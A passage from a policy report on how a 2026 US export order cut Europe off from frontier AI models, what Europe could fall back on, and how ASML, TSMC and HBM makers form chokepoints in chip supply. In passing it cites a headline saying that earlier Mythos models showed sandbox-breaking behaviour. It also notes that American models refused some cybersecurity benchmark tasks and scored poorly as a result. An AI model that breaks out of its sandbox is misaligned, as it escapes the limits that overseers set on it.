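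There is little sign that European objections brought this about. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised the US government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing capacity for official testing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also met Trump at the G7 summit in France, where governments discussed a scheme for "trusted partners". The order was also hard for Washington to sustain, because it kept foreign researchers at an American lab away from the models they were building. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) predicted on 19 June that access would probably return, partly for that reason.

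ENISA had to wait until September for Mythos 5. On the 10th, the Commission confirmed that the agency had the model and was testing it. The access was for defensive purposes only and did not include version 5.1, which was already out, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Export controls directly account for only 18 of the roughly 100 days that had passed since the expansion of Glasswing. The two sides had also spent months negotiating the nature and scope of the access. OpenAI gave ENISA GPT-6 Astra within about a week of releasing it, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, so long delays are not inevitable.

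The EU's law may have helped a little. IAPP reported that Regnier said in the spring that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August. In September he credited "constructive collaboration" instead, and nobody outside the talks knows how much the new powers contributed.

A lab can also withhold a model without being ordered to. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute, though comparable American organisations had it, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called this only the start, and thought a British strategy that relied on the institute's access beyond two years was "unserious". However, Help Net Security's *Claude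 Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the institute did test the model behind the next release, Mythos 5.2, before its launch in November. Britain has had early access most of the time so far, but it apparently has no right to it.

### Why nobody can stockpile a rented model

A bank that rents Fable 5 never receives the model's weights, which stay on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners. Anthropic can end the service simply by having those servers reject requests for the model. A chip factory that already has a lithography machine is much safer, because the machine can keep printing chips after an export ban, at least until it needs a part or repair that only the manufacturer can provide.

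The bank can't stockpile access, either. A country that fears an oil embargo can store oil, but a bank can't store answers to questions it hasn't asked yet. Prepaid credits are worthless while the provider is barred from serving the bank. The bank does keep whatever the model has already produced, such as software or a list of flaws in the bank's systems, which is a good reason to use a powerful model heavily while it is available.

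Putting the servers in Europe would not have helped in June, because the order restricted access by the user's nationality, not by the location of the hardware. A contract may entitle the bank to compensation, but it cannot allow an American company to break American law.

Open-weight models are the only kind that a European organisation can store, and no order from Washington or Beijing can delete a copy on a disk in Frankfurt. But the copy will become outdated, and the organisation has no guarantee of getting the next version.

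### How good the fallbacks are

How much Europe should concede for guaranteed access to frontier models depends on what it would have without the guarantee. Suppose a year with frontier models is worth F to Europe, and a year with the best model nobody can revoke is worth B. A year-long cut-off then costs Europe F − B. If the chance of a cut-off in a given year is p, a perfect guarantee is worth about p × (F − B) per year, plus whatever Europeans would pay to avoid the uncertainty. For example, if F exceeded B by €100 billion and the chance were one in ten, the guarantee would be worth about €10 billion a year. These numbers are invented, and no one has good estimates of the real ones. But a better fallback is useful even to a government that intends to bargain, because it raises B and so reduces how much the government should concede.

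In June the easiest fallback was another American model. Anthropic's customers could go back to Opus 4.8 or switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AI Frontiers considered comparable to Fable 5. Switching to another American model is possible when an order names two models from one company. If an order covered every American lab, Europeans would need models that they or someone else outside the United States controlled.

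Mistral pitched its Large 4 model to businesses afraid of losing access to closed AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. Mistral trained it in Europe and published the weights in October 2026, within weeks of the first preview. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one index. Large 4 scores higher on it than any other model from outside the United States and China, but lower than several Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The table compares these scores with those of two American models, taken from news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei* ("Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 for everyone").

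| Model | Country | Index score | Size (parameters) | Cost per test task | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | US | 65 | not public | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | US | 57 | not public | – | – |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | China | 46 | 1.0 trillion | $0.13 | 13 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 45 | 753 billion | $2.01 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 44 | 2.8 trillion | $2.00 | 35 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | China | 42 | 320 billion | $0.25 | 4 |
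| Mistral Large 4 | France | 38 | 1.05 trillion | $1.13 | 14 |

The gap between the American models and the others is large, but it is approximate because the American scores are from November, the others are from October, and the firm sometimes revises its index. Large 4 is 27 points behind the leader, and the best Chinese open-weight model is 19 behind. ECFR compared Large 4 with a model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and put the French model about 14 months behind. AI Frontiers wrote in June that open models were only months behind the frontier. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the security institute RUSI, calls that estimate widely cited but open to challenge.

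The last column of the table is a lower bound on the hardware needed. It assumes one byte of memory per parameter and 80 gigabytes per Nvidia H100, and leaves out the extra memory a model needs while running. In practice, an organisation could run Large 4 on two standard servers with eight accelerators each, which a bank or a ministry could afford. One per cent of the EU's estimated 850,000 H100-equivalents would supply roughly 500 such installations. But if all of Europe lost its American models at once, millions of users would need the EU's accelerators at the same time, and American companies own many of them.

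Cost is a weakness of the European option. Large 4 costs nearly nine times as much per test task as MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model of about the same size. The launch discount only halved the difference.

Mistral did better in cybersecurity, the field that set off the June dispute. On CyberGym, a test of security work from start to finish, Large 4 scored 82%, ahead of the Chinese models. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, but these scores are a poor measure of their ability because the American models declined some of the tasks. On another security test, Astra scored 37% and Large 4 scored 16%. Still, defenders who cannot get into a programme for vetted users may well get more help from a weaker model if the stronger ones refuse their requests.

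The Chinese models are the better fallback on measured ability and often on price. Running them on European hardware keeps European data out of Chinese hands and prevents the developer from cutting off access, but whatever the developer trained into the model is still hard to detect from outside. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that Britain should not rely on Chinese open models "for obvious reasons". In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen also warns against counting on commercial companies to keep publishing weights. The same could be said of Mistral, and Hein concludes that Europe needs several providers of its own.

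### Building a frontier model together

Several countries could also pool their money to build a model that none could afford alone. Researchers at Oxford have proposed a blueprint for multinational development, and the policy writer Anton Leicht discusses joint development in "The Moonshot". After the June order, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with shared investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. AI Frontiers suggested basing shared procurement on the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft that several European governments bought together.

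Reaching the frontier would take far more money than European AI programmes have ever spent. AI Frontiers put Meta's capital spending for 2026 at $125 billion, more than Germany's defence budget, and noted that Meta's models still did not match those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A government could therefore spend that much and still not reach the frontier. Tarassenko believes that the Turing Institute could lead a team to train a British model for millions of pounds instead of billions. Such a model could be useful for public services, but nothing in the table suggests that a frontier model can be built for that price.

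A lack of compute would limit a joint project as much as a lack of money. The project would need a training site like Anthropic's in Indiana, and Europe has no publicly reported site of that size. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen adds that Europe lacks the electricity, and that German generation has fallen back to its 1985 level.

Building a European model would also mostly shift Europe's dependence from American models to American chips. Mistral trained Large 4 on Nvidia chips, and a joint project would almost certainly do the same, at least at first. Washington has restricted chip exports too. Under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, much of eastern Europe would have had worse access to American AI chips than western Europe. Unlike access to American models, though, chips are physical goods that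 a project can keep using for years after they arrive. The project also keeps the weights of any model it trains.

### The dispute over how much Europe needs the frontier

Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can compete with the United States in building models like Mythos or Fable 5. He would rather Europe secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. Europe 2031 also puts access first, and the American rationing in its scenario would make such a deal harder for countries that waited. Contracts alone cannot stop an American export order, so Röttger's plan depends on the trade threats.

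The economist Cristina Caffarra and the technology-policy researcher Frederike Kaltheuner reject the idea that access is worth almost any sacrifice. The events of June partly support them. AI Frontiers, which argues that Europe should secure access, judged that most work in the European economy did not require the most capable models, and that companies often choose a cheaper Chinese model because it is good enough. American models were also not yet deeply embedded in European public administration or critical infrastructure. The Next Web reported that British hospitals and financial firms had integrated Fable 5 into their workflows, but the model had been public for only three days when access was cut, so few of them can have depended on it heavily.

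For the same reason, the June cutoff was too mild a test to show that Europe can do without frontier models. The order removed a brand-new model for less than three weeks, and close substitutes stayed on sale. If an order shut off all the American models that a company had built its processes around, the company would have to rebuild and recheck those processes with a weaker model such as Large 4. Geiping expects such a shutdown to cause serious economic damage because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is used throughout ordinary business.

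A lag is hardest to accept in cybersecurity, because a defender with last year's model may face an attacker with this year's. Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first two months. Europeans benefit when an American company repairs software used worldwide, but nobody will do the same for a control system found only in European power stations unless its operators, or someone they trust, can get access to these models. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. If so, a defender who is 14 months behind the frontier could be exposed for months. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, said that Europe was "better off without these models" because of the security risks, but keeping them out of Europe would not stop attackers elsewhere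 from using them.

RUSI offers a better reason for restraint, which is that attention to frontier models can distract from basic protections such as proper authentication and resistance to phishing. The British minister similarly told the Lords that many ordinary precautions also help protect against the new models. These precautions cost far less than a frontier model, and a government could take them without anyone's permission, whatever it decided about access. They would also reduce what it stood to lose in another cut-off.

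Outside security, the harm from losing access depends largely on whether the gap between American models and the alternatives widens. AI Frontiers argued that the economic cost would compound only if restrictions persisted and the American models pulled well ahead, and in June it considered neither likely soon. But even if the lag stays at 14 months, the gap in capability will grow if models improve faster each year. A fallback that is adequate for most office work in 2026 may then leave European firms at a serious disadvantage in 2029.

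## ASML's lithography machines: how they work and what withholding them would do

Europe has no good substitute for the best American models, and the United States has none for ASML's EUV machines, but a cutoff of the models would take effect much sooner. A lab can end access to its models within hours, while a chipmaker that cannot buy new EUV machines can keep making chips with the ones it has. If ASML stopped selling EUV machines for a year, the world would lose few AI accelerators that year but a great many in the years after.

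### From a droplet of tin to a printed chip

A chip consists of dozens of patterned layers, built up on a wafer (a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across). For each layer the chipmaker coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it. The chipmaker then washes away the softened resist, etches the material underneath and starts on the next layer. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, gives the formula for the smallest feature a machine can print:

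CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of that feature. It shrinks when the wavelength of the light (λ) gets shorter or when the numerical aperture (NA), which describes how well the optics gather and focus light, gets larger. The factor k₁ covers the rest of the process. With k₁ at 0.3, an illustrative value, the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, with light of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, print features of about 43 nanometres. A standard EUV machine, with light of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, gets down to about 12. The newest type, called High-NA, has an aperture of 0.55 and reaches about 7. (Names such as "3 nm" are labels for generations of chip manufacturing and no longer measure anything on the chip.)

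Light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres is very hard to make. Inside the machine, a nozzle releases some 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second, and a laser hits each droplet more than once. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study of Dutch leverage by Dylan, a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the number of hits at two. Patel, a chip analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, put it at three in a March 2026 interview. Before the last pulse, the laser spreads the droplet into the right shape. The last pulse then heats the tin to about 220,000 degrees Celsius, which makes it give off EUV light.

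Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror consists of hundreds of layers, each only nanometres thick. The mirrors direct the light onto the mask, a reflective plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and then shrink the reflected image and focus it on the wafer. The machine prints the same pattern dozens of times, moving the wafer each time, until the wafer is full. Each new layer has to line up with the one below it to within a few nanometres, or the wires in one layer will miss the contacts in the next.

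By Patel's count, a 3 nm-generation wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, about 20 of which use EUV. Turning a blank wafer into finished chips can take six months.

### What the older machines can make

DUV machines still print most of the layers in the world's chips, including about 50 of the 70 on that 3 nm wafer. The most capable DUV machines, called immersion machines, keep a thin film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture. Dylan says immersion machines are used for chips from the 40 nm generation down to 7 nm, and EUV for 5 nm and below.

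The limit of DUV machines is economic as much as physical. A chipmaker can print finer lines than one DUV exposure allows by splitting a pattern over several masks and printing them in turn, a technique called multiple patterning. If each of the 20 EUV layers needed three DUV exposures instead, the wafer would go through 110 rounds of lithography rather than 70. Each extra round adds coating, etching and cleaning, and another chance of misalignment. *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* (van der Lugt, 2024) concludes that highly advanced chips can be made without the most advanced tools, but that so much repetition rules out mass production.

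Memory makers would suffer less from a return to DUV. According to Chen's *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, only about ten layers of an advanced memory chip are too fine for a single DUV exposure. A memory maker without enough EUV machines could therefore still make chips, though with more steps and at higher cost.

Europe's control over DUV is also weaker, because ASML competes with Nikon in immersion machines and with Nikon and Canon in DUV as a whole. Refusing to sell DUV machines would affect far more than AI, because carmakers and industrial firms, many of them European, depend on the ordinary chips these machines produce.

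### Why nobody else sells an EUV machine

Much of the early research on EUV was American. When Congress cut the Department of Energy's funding for it in 1996, Intel set up a consortium, EUV-LLC, to continue the work. ASML and the German optics company Zeiss started their own consortium in 1998, and the two consortia merged a year later. Trade tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. ASML received a licence to make EUV machines, and two years after the merger it bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company and the other licence holder. By Dylan's account, this left ASML as the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

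Estimates of what EUV cost to develop suggest that a rival starting now would need tens of billions of euros, and it would be competing with a company that spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025 alone. It would also need suppliers, since ASML buys about 80% of its materials, measured by cost, and the hardest parts come from companies that have no equal. Zeiss is the only source of the mirrors and other optics, under an exclusive arrangement. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, builds the light source around a laser from the German company Trumpf, and each source has more than 450,000 components. In Connecticut, ASML makes the stage that holds the mask.

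ASML says that Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography machines it can produce, and that without Zeiss it would effectively have to stop doing business. The European chokepoint therefore depends partly on a German company. The parts from California and Connecticut are one reason American export law also applies to ASML.

A rival would need some knowledge that isn't written down. ASML stations engineers beside its customers' machines, and jobs such as replacing the wiring around the nozzle of the light source take skills that people learn only through practice. ASML says engineers with the right expertise are scarce and it usually cannot hire them from other industries.

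China has the strongest reason to build its own EUV machine, since no Western government will let it buy one. Public evidence on its progress is thin. Patel thought in March 2026 that China might have some EUV capability by the end of the decade, and that nobody else was close. In July, Casteels (2026) reported in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* that the US commerce secretary had told ASML's executives that one of its EUV machines may have reached China. ASML denied this and said it could account for every installed machine through remote telemetry. A smuggled machine would be of limited use for production without replacement parts and people who can maintain it, but engineers could learn a good deal by taking it apart.

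Canon's nanoimprint method presses the circuit pattern into the resist with a physical stamp instead of projecting it with light, so it needs no tin plasma or Zeiss mirrors. But the stamp touches every wafer, and its tiny features wear down. Dylan says Canon hasn't solved this despite years of investment, and reports that analysts don't expect nanoimprint to replace EUV in leading-edge production soon. Attempts to draw patterns with many electron beams at once, or to use chemicals that arrange themselves into patterns, have so far met similar difficulties.

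A European government can therefore probably count on ASML's EUV monopoly for several more years. But the best estimate of when it might end comes from one analyst's passing remark, and a refusal to sell would give the United States, Japan and South Korea the same motive China already has to develop its own EUV machines.

### Output, prices and customers

Published figures for ASML's EUV output are often about 40 or about 70 machines a year, and both are roughly right for different years. ASML's *Financial performance* records sales of 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, of which four were High-NA. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 standard EUV machines and around 130 DUV immersion machines. It planned to increase standard EUV capacity by 30% in 2027, which would make about 85 machines, and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would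 make about 110.

ASML's capacity for 2026 is slightly below Patel's figure of about 70 machines, but its plans for the following years exceed his forecast. He expected output to reach only a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, even if the supply chain expanded very aggressively.

Published prices vary too. heise online's *Lithography systems* gives €170 million to €200 million for a standard EUV machine and about €350 million for a High-NA one, while Patel gives $300 million to $400 million. ASML's revenue suggests an average between these estimates. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts EUV machine sales in 2025 at €11.6 billion, or €242 million per machine. If the four High-NA machines cost €350 million each, the standard ones averaged about €232 million. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports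 sales of 17 machines for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an average of €241 million.

Very few companies buy these machines. ASML's largest customer, which Casteels identifies as TSMC, made up 23.9% of its sales in 2025, and the two largest together made up 38%. China accounted for 29.1% of sales (none of it EUV machines), Taiwan for 25.5% and South Korea for 25%. ASML expects China's share to fall to about 20% in 2026, according to International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

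ASML sells very little in Europe. Its tax report shows 2025 sales of €0.5 billion in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, about 1.5% of the total, and that region includes Israel. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, put Europe's own share at less than 1%. Halting EUV sales would therefore close no European chip factory, but ASML would lose its most valuable product line, which brought in more than a third of its revenue in 2025.

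The effect of withholding machines depends on whether ASML refuses one customer or all of them. Fouquet said in October 2026 that planned supply would not meet demand in 2027 or 2028, and some customers were already asking about deliveries in 2030. With demand exceeding supply, ASML could refuse a single buyer and lose little revenue, because another would take the machine. For the same reason, the refusal would do little to reduce the world's supply of chips.

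### Refusing new machines or withdrawing service

A government could use ASML's position by stopping deliveries of new machines or by stopping ASML from servicing those it has already sold. Patel estimates that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in March 2026. About 95% of all the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so a ban on new machines would prevent growth but leave existing production untouched.

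Withdrawing service would disrupt production on machines that chipmakers already have. ASML earned €8.2 billion from service and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its revenue. This business covers spare parts, software, maintenance and improvements that let an old machine process more wafers. A government that banned new machines but allowed upgrades would leave chipmakers one way to keep increasing output. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would prohibit both selling and servicing advanced machines for Chinese chipmakers, so American legislators evidently think servicing matters in its own right.

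It is not publicly known how quickly machines would fail without ASML's parts and expert help. If there are 275 installed machines and each works 90% of the time, as Patel assumes, a drop to 69% would remove the output of 65 machines, which is as many as ASML can build in 2026. A drop to 45% would halve the world's EUV capacity.

The decline would probably be uneven. A machine with a broken light source might stop within days, while a working one could run until it needed a part that nobody had in stock. Chipmakers hold some spares, could take parts from one machine to repair another, and would try to hire ASML's local engineers. ASML warns investors that customers may do more of their own servicing or find other suppliers for it. The US government might also order ASML's San Diego subsidiary to keep supplying light-source parts.

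Chips already past their last EUV step would still reach the market. Epoch AI estimates, in the *Methodology* for its data on chip components, that an accelerator is sold about ten weeks after its logic wafer is finished, so buyers might notice a shortage about three months after the machines began to fail. Disrupting machines already in use would work much faster than a ban on new ones could. It would also be a far more hostile act, because customers paid for these machines on the understanding that ASML would keep them running.

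### One year without new machines

The effect of a ban on new machines is easier to estimate. The table estimates how much AI computing power the 65 standard EUV machines that ASML can build in 2026 could support in a year if chipmakers used them only for AI. Most inputs come from Patel's figures for Rubin, the generation of Nvidia accelerators after Blackwell.

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
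| New machines | 65 | ASML, capacity for 2026 |
| Wafers exposed per machine per hour | 75 | Patel |
| Working hours per year | 7,884 | 90% of 8,760 hours |
| EUV exposures per year | 38.4 million | 65 × 75 × 7,884 |
| Exposures for 3 nm logic wafers | 21.1 million | 55% of the total; the rest go to memory and 5 nm chips |
| EUV exposures per 3 nm wafer | 20 | Patel |
| 3 nm wafers per year | 1.06 million | 21.1 million ÷ 20 |
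| Accelerators per 3 nm wafer | 9 | assumption, explained below |
| Accelerators per year | about 9.5 million | 1.06 million × 9 |
| Computing power per year | about 19 gigawatts | at 2 kilowatts per accelerator |

Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Rubin accelerators takes 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 of 5 nm logic and 170,000 of memory, which together need about 2 million EUV exposures. One EUV machine makes about 590,000 exposures a year, so making the chips for a gigawatt takes roughly three and a half machines running for a year. At his prices, those machines cost about $1.2 billion, and the gigawatt data centre that depends on them costs about $50 billion.

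The figure of nine accelerators per wafer follows from assuming that each accelerator, with its share of cooling and other equipment, needs 2 kilowatts. A wafer has room for about 60 of the largest possible dies, enough for about 30 Rubin accelerators at two dies each. Part of the difference is because some dies are faulty and Patel's 55,000 wafers also have to supply the ordinary processors and network chips that surround the accelerators. A different assumption about power would change the number of accelerators but not the 19 gigawatts, which depend only on his wafer count.

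Nineteen gigawatts is an upper limit, since chipmakers also use EUV for phones and personal computers. If half of the new capacity went to AI, the loss from withholding the machines would be about 10 gigawatts a year. The Europe 2031 forecast implies that the world added about 36 gigawatts of AI computing power in 2026, so the yearly loss would equal between a quarter and a half of that amount.

The speed of the machines is the least certain input. ASML specifies 220 wafers an hour for its current standard model, nearly three times Patel's figure, and at that speed the 65 machines would support 56 gigawatts. Patel's figure is probably closer to what factories achieve. Chen concluded that SK Hynix would need the roughly 20 EUV machines it ordered only if each processed well under 100 wafers an hour in practice.

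Comparing deliveries with the number of installed machines avoids this problem. Adding 65 machines to 275 makes 340, so a year without deliveries would leave chipmakers with about a fifth fewer EUV machines than they would otherwise have had. If old and new machines worked equally fast, capacity would also be about a fifth lower, whatever their speed. New machines are faster, so the loss would be somewhat larger.

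Buyers of accelerators would notice little effect at first. If a new machine takes four months to reach full production, its first wafers take up to six months to finish, and turning the finished logic into a sold accelerator takes another ten weeks, the first cancelled delivery would reduce the supply of accelerators about a year later. The last cancelled delivery, due at the end of the ban, would reduce supply about two years after the ban began. Chip prices would rise sooner because buyers would expect the shortage.

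How long the loss lasted would depend on what ASML did during the ban. If it kept building and stored the machines, it could deliver them all once the ban ended, and customers would catch up fairly quickly. But it would have to hold unsold machines worth nearly €16 billion at present prices. If it stopped building, its suppliers would lose orders and perhaps trained staff, and the gap would remain for years.

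### Who would run short first

A ban on new machines would hurt the companies that are expanding fastest, which in 2026 include the memory makers. Memory makers accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter. SK Hynix has ordered 20 machines, equal to almost a third of ASML's output for 2026, and would struggle to expand its production of high-bandwidth memory without them. A ban would hurt both Samsung's memory business and its logic business.

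TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced logic capacity, so it could keep more production going than any other chipmaker during a ban on new machines, but it would lose the most if ASML withdrew service. TSMC and Samsung both committed to High-NA machines in the third quarter of 2026, and a ban would delay the chips they plan to make with those machines. Intel has a smaller advanced-chip business to sustain it during a ban, and it needs new machines to catch up with TSMC.

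A chip shortage would reach the frontier labs later in the supply chain, and their suppliers could outbid many other buyers for the remaining chips. Phone and computer makers would probably lose supply first. But Patel argues that AI has already taken nearly all the capacity these industries can spare, which would leave the labs with little protection.

The immediate losses would also fall mostly outside the United States. Taiwan and South Korea together bought 63% of ASML's equipment in the third quarter of 2026, while the United States bought 13%. A ban limited to factories in the United States would miss most of the production that American labs rely on. A European government would have to stop deliveries to Taiwan and South Korea to cut the labs' supply of accelerators substantially, and those are two of the countries it would most want on its side in a dispute with Washington.

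## Chip factories, memory and materials: who controls each

Taiwan and South Korea, which would lose most from a ban on ASML's machines, control their own chokepoints in manufacturing and memory. Japan and China produce materials that are hard to buy elsewhere. An accelerator needs all of these inputs, so the Netherlands is one of several countries that could hold up production. European companies also work at many other steps, but a large market share gives them little leverage if customers can switch to a rival within months.

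### TSMC's factories and packaging lines

TSMC is pulling further ahead of other foundries. Chang and Huang (2026), in *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*, report that TSMC's share of foundry revenue rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives the latest figure, 72.5% for the second quarter. These shares cover chips of every generation, and TSMC's share of advanced capacity is higher.

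The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that Samsung came second in that quarter with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%. TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm lines were already full. If they stopped, no other company would have nearly enough capacity to take over.

Building that capacity would take years, and few companies could try. *Navigating the great game of chokepoints* (Teer, de Ruijter and Rademaker, 2024) counts more than 20 companies that made the world's most advanced chips in 2000 but only two, TSMC and Samsung, in 2022. Even with its own engineers and proven methods, TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and didn't start volume production until the end of 2024. A newcomer would need longer. Bruegel points out that much of the know-how is unwritten and belongs to a small pool of experienced engineers, and that Taiwan and South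 Korea have little interest in sharing it.

Advanced packaging is almost as concentrated as leading-edge chip manufacturing but easier to replace. It joins logic and memory on a base with very fine wiring, because ordinary circuit boards cannot carry data between them fast enough. Intel and specialist packaging companies such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States can do similar work, and the machines required are far simpler than an EUV scanner. With enough money, these companies could probably replace most of TSMC's packaging in two or three years. Europe does almost none of this work.

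### Why the Dresden factory will not make frontier AI chips

TSMC is building a factory in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and NXP as minority partners, and plans to start production by the end of 2027. The factory will use 28/22 nm and 16/12 nm processes. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use a process from the 5 nm generation, and its Rubin accelerators use a 3 nm one. The most advanced process planned for Dresden belongs to the generation Nvidia used in 2017 for its V100 accelerator, which does about an eighth as many calculations per second as an H100.

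The partners chose these older processes because their customers want them. Bruegel notes that European demand for chips comes mainly from carmakers and industrial firms, which don't rely on the most advanced ones. In July 2025, Intel cancelled its planned advanced factory in Magdeburg, and its chief executive blamed a lack of customer commitments. A European factory for frontier chips would have to win orders from American designers who already have a supplier in Taiwan. It would also have to import the memory and probably send its wafers to Asia for packaging.

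Sending wafers abroad for packaging also creates dependence, even for simple chips. Nexperia, a Dutch-based company with a Chinese owner, makes wafers in Hamburg and ships them to Dongguan in China for cutting and packaging. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government froze Nexperia's assets because the company was moving know-how to China. Beijing then blocked exports of the packaged chips to the EU, European carmakers panicked, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention. Many companies can cut and package such chips, but the carmakers couldn't wait for Nexperia's customers and suppliers to arrange it elsewhere.

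### Memory and the concentration index

In the second quarter of 2026 SK Hynix had 50% of the revenue from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). (The total is 101%, presumably because of rounding.) The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, is therefore:

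50² + 33² + 18² = 2,500 + 1,089 + 324 = 3,913

Squaring the shares gives large suppliers extra weight, so SK Hynix, with half of the market, contributes 64% of the score. A monopoly would score 10,000, and dividing that by 3,913 gives about 2.6, so the market is as concentrated as one with about 2.6 equal suppliers. Akimitsu's HBM score is higher, at 4,174, because it uses shares from 2025, when SK Hynix was further ahead.

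South Korea's government can give orders to both SK Hynix and Samsung, so the index can also be calculated by country, which gives 83² + 18², or 7,213. The gap between counting by company and by country is larger for frontier models, for which Akimitsu puts the index at around 490 by developer and 5,539 by country.

The score also depends on which products the analyst puts in the same market. ASML has a monopoly on EUV, and a chipmaker can't use an etching machine to print a pattern instead. But the market can look competitive if the analyst groups all wafer-processing equipment together. ASML and four other companies sell 70% of that equipment worldwide, and if they had equal shares, they would add only 980 points to the index.

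The index also doesn't measure how long buyers would need to find another supplier. Gallium production scores 9,804, almost the same as EUV lithography, although other countries could restart gallium production much sooner than anyone could copy an EUV machine. In HBM, an established rival can gain market share quickly. Samsung's share rose from 15% to 33% in a year, according to *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* ("Samsung's HBM share leaps from 21% to 33% in the second quarter") (박, 2026). Samsung already had factories, engineers and a relationship with Nvidia, all of which a new company would lack.

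### The memory shortage of 2026

If one of the three HBM makers stopped deliveries now, the other two could not fill the gap. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) reports that demand for memory has already outgrown what the three can supply. DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, had the steepest price rises in the second quarter. HBM was cheaper on average than a year earlier, because prices of the older generation had fallen and the new one, HBM4, was late. But the two products compete for the same factories, and HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of storage, so making more HBM leaves less memory for other buyers.

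The shortage will probably last for years. Micron expects it to continue beyond 2027, even though it has brought forward the first shipments from a new Taiwanese factory to mid-2027, according to 김 (2026), in *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중* ("After Samsung, Micron too passes $1 billion in HBM4 sales"). UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers for at least half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. Most new capacity for flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, will arrive in 2029 or later.

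The most likely fourth supplier is CXMT, a Chinese company. It had 9% of the DRAM market in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). With a second factory in Beijing, it expects to process about 600,000 wafers a month, close to Samsung's 650,000 to 700,000. Apple has reportedly asked the Trump administration for permission to use CXMT's chips. CXMT has so far grown mainly by selling ordinary memory, and the research firm Counterpoint thinks CXMT's share could fall as the Korean companies deliver more HBM4. If CXMT learns to make HBM in large quantities, South Korea's hold on the market will weaken, and China will be the first to benefit.

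Europe has had no large memory maker since Qimonda, a German company with a factory in Dresden, became insolvent in 2009. Europe influences memory production only through the machines and materials it sells to Korean and American companies.

### The other machines in a chip factory

Applied Materials and Lam Research, both in California, are the leading makers of machines that deposit thin films on the wafer and etch them away. A third Californian company, KLA, leads in inspection. Tokyo Electron of Japan competes in deposition and etching, and makes the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop the pattern afterwards. Nearly every EUV scanner works beside one of these coating machines, so Japan could make some of ASML's machines much less useful by withholding the coating machines.

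A chipmaker can sometimes replace an etching or deposition machine with a competitor's, but adjusting the process and testing the results on finished chips can take a year or more. If all American machines became unavailable, Japanese and European companies would need several years to expand and to develop the types of machine they don't make.

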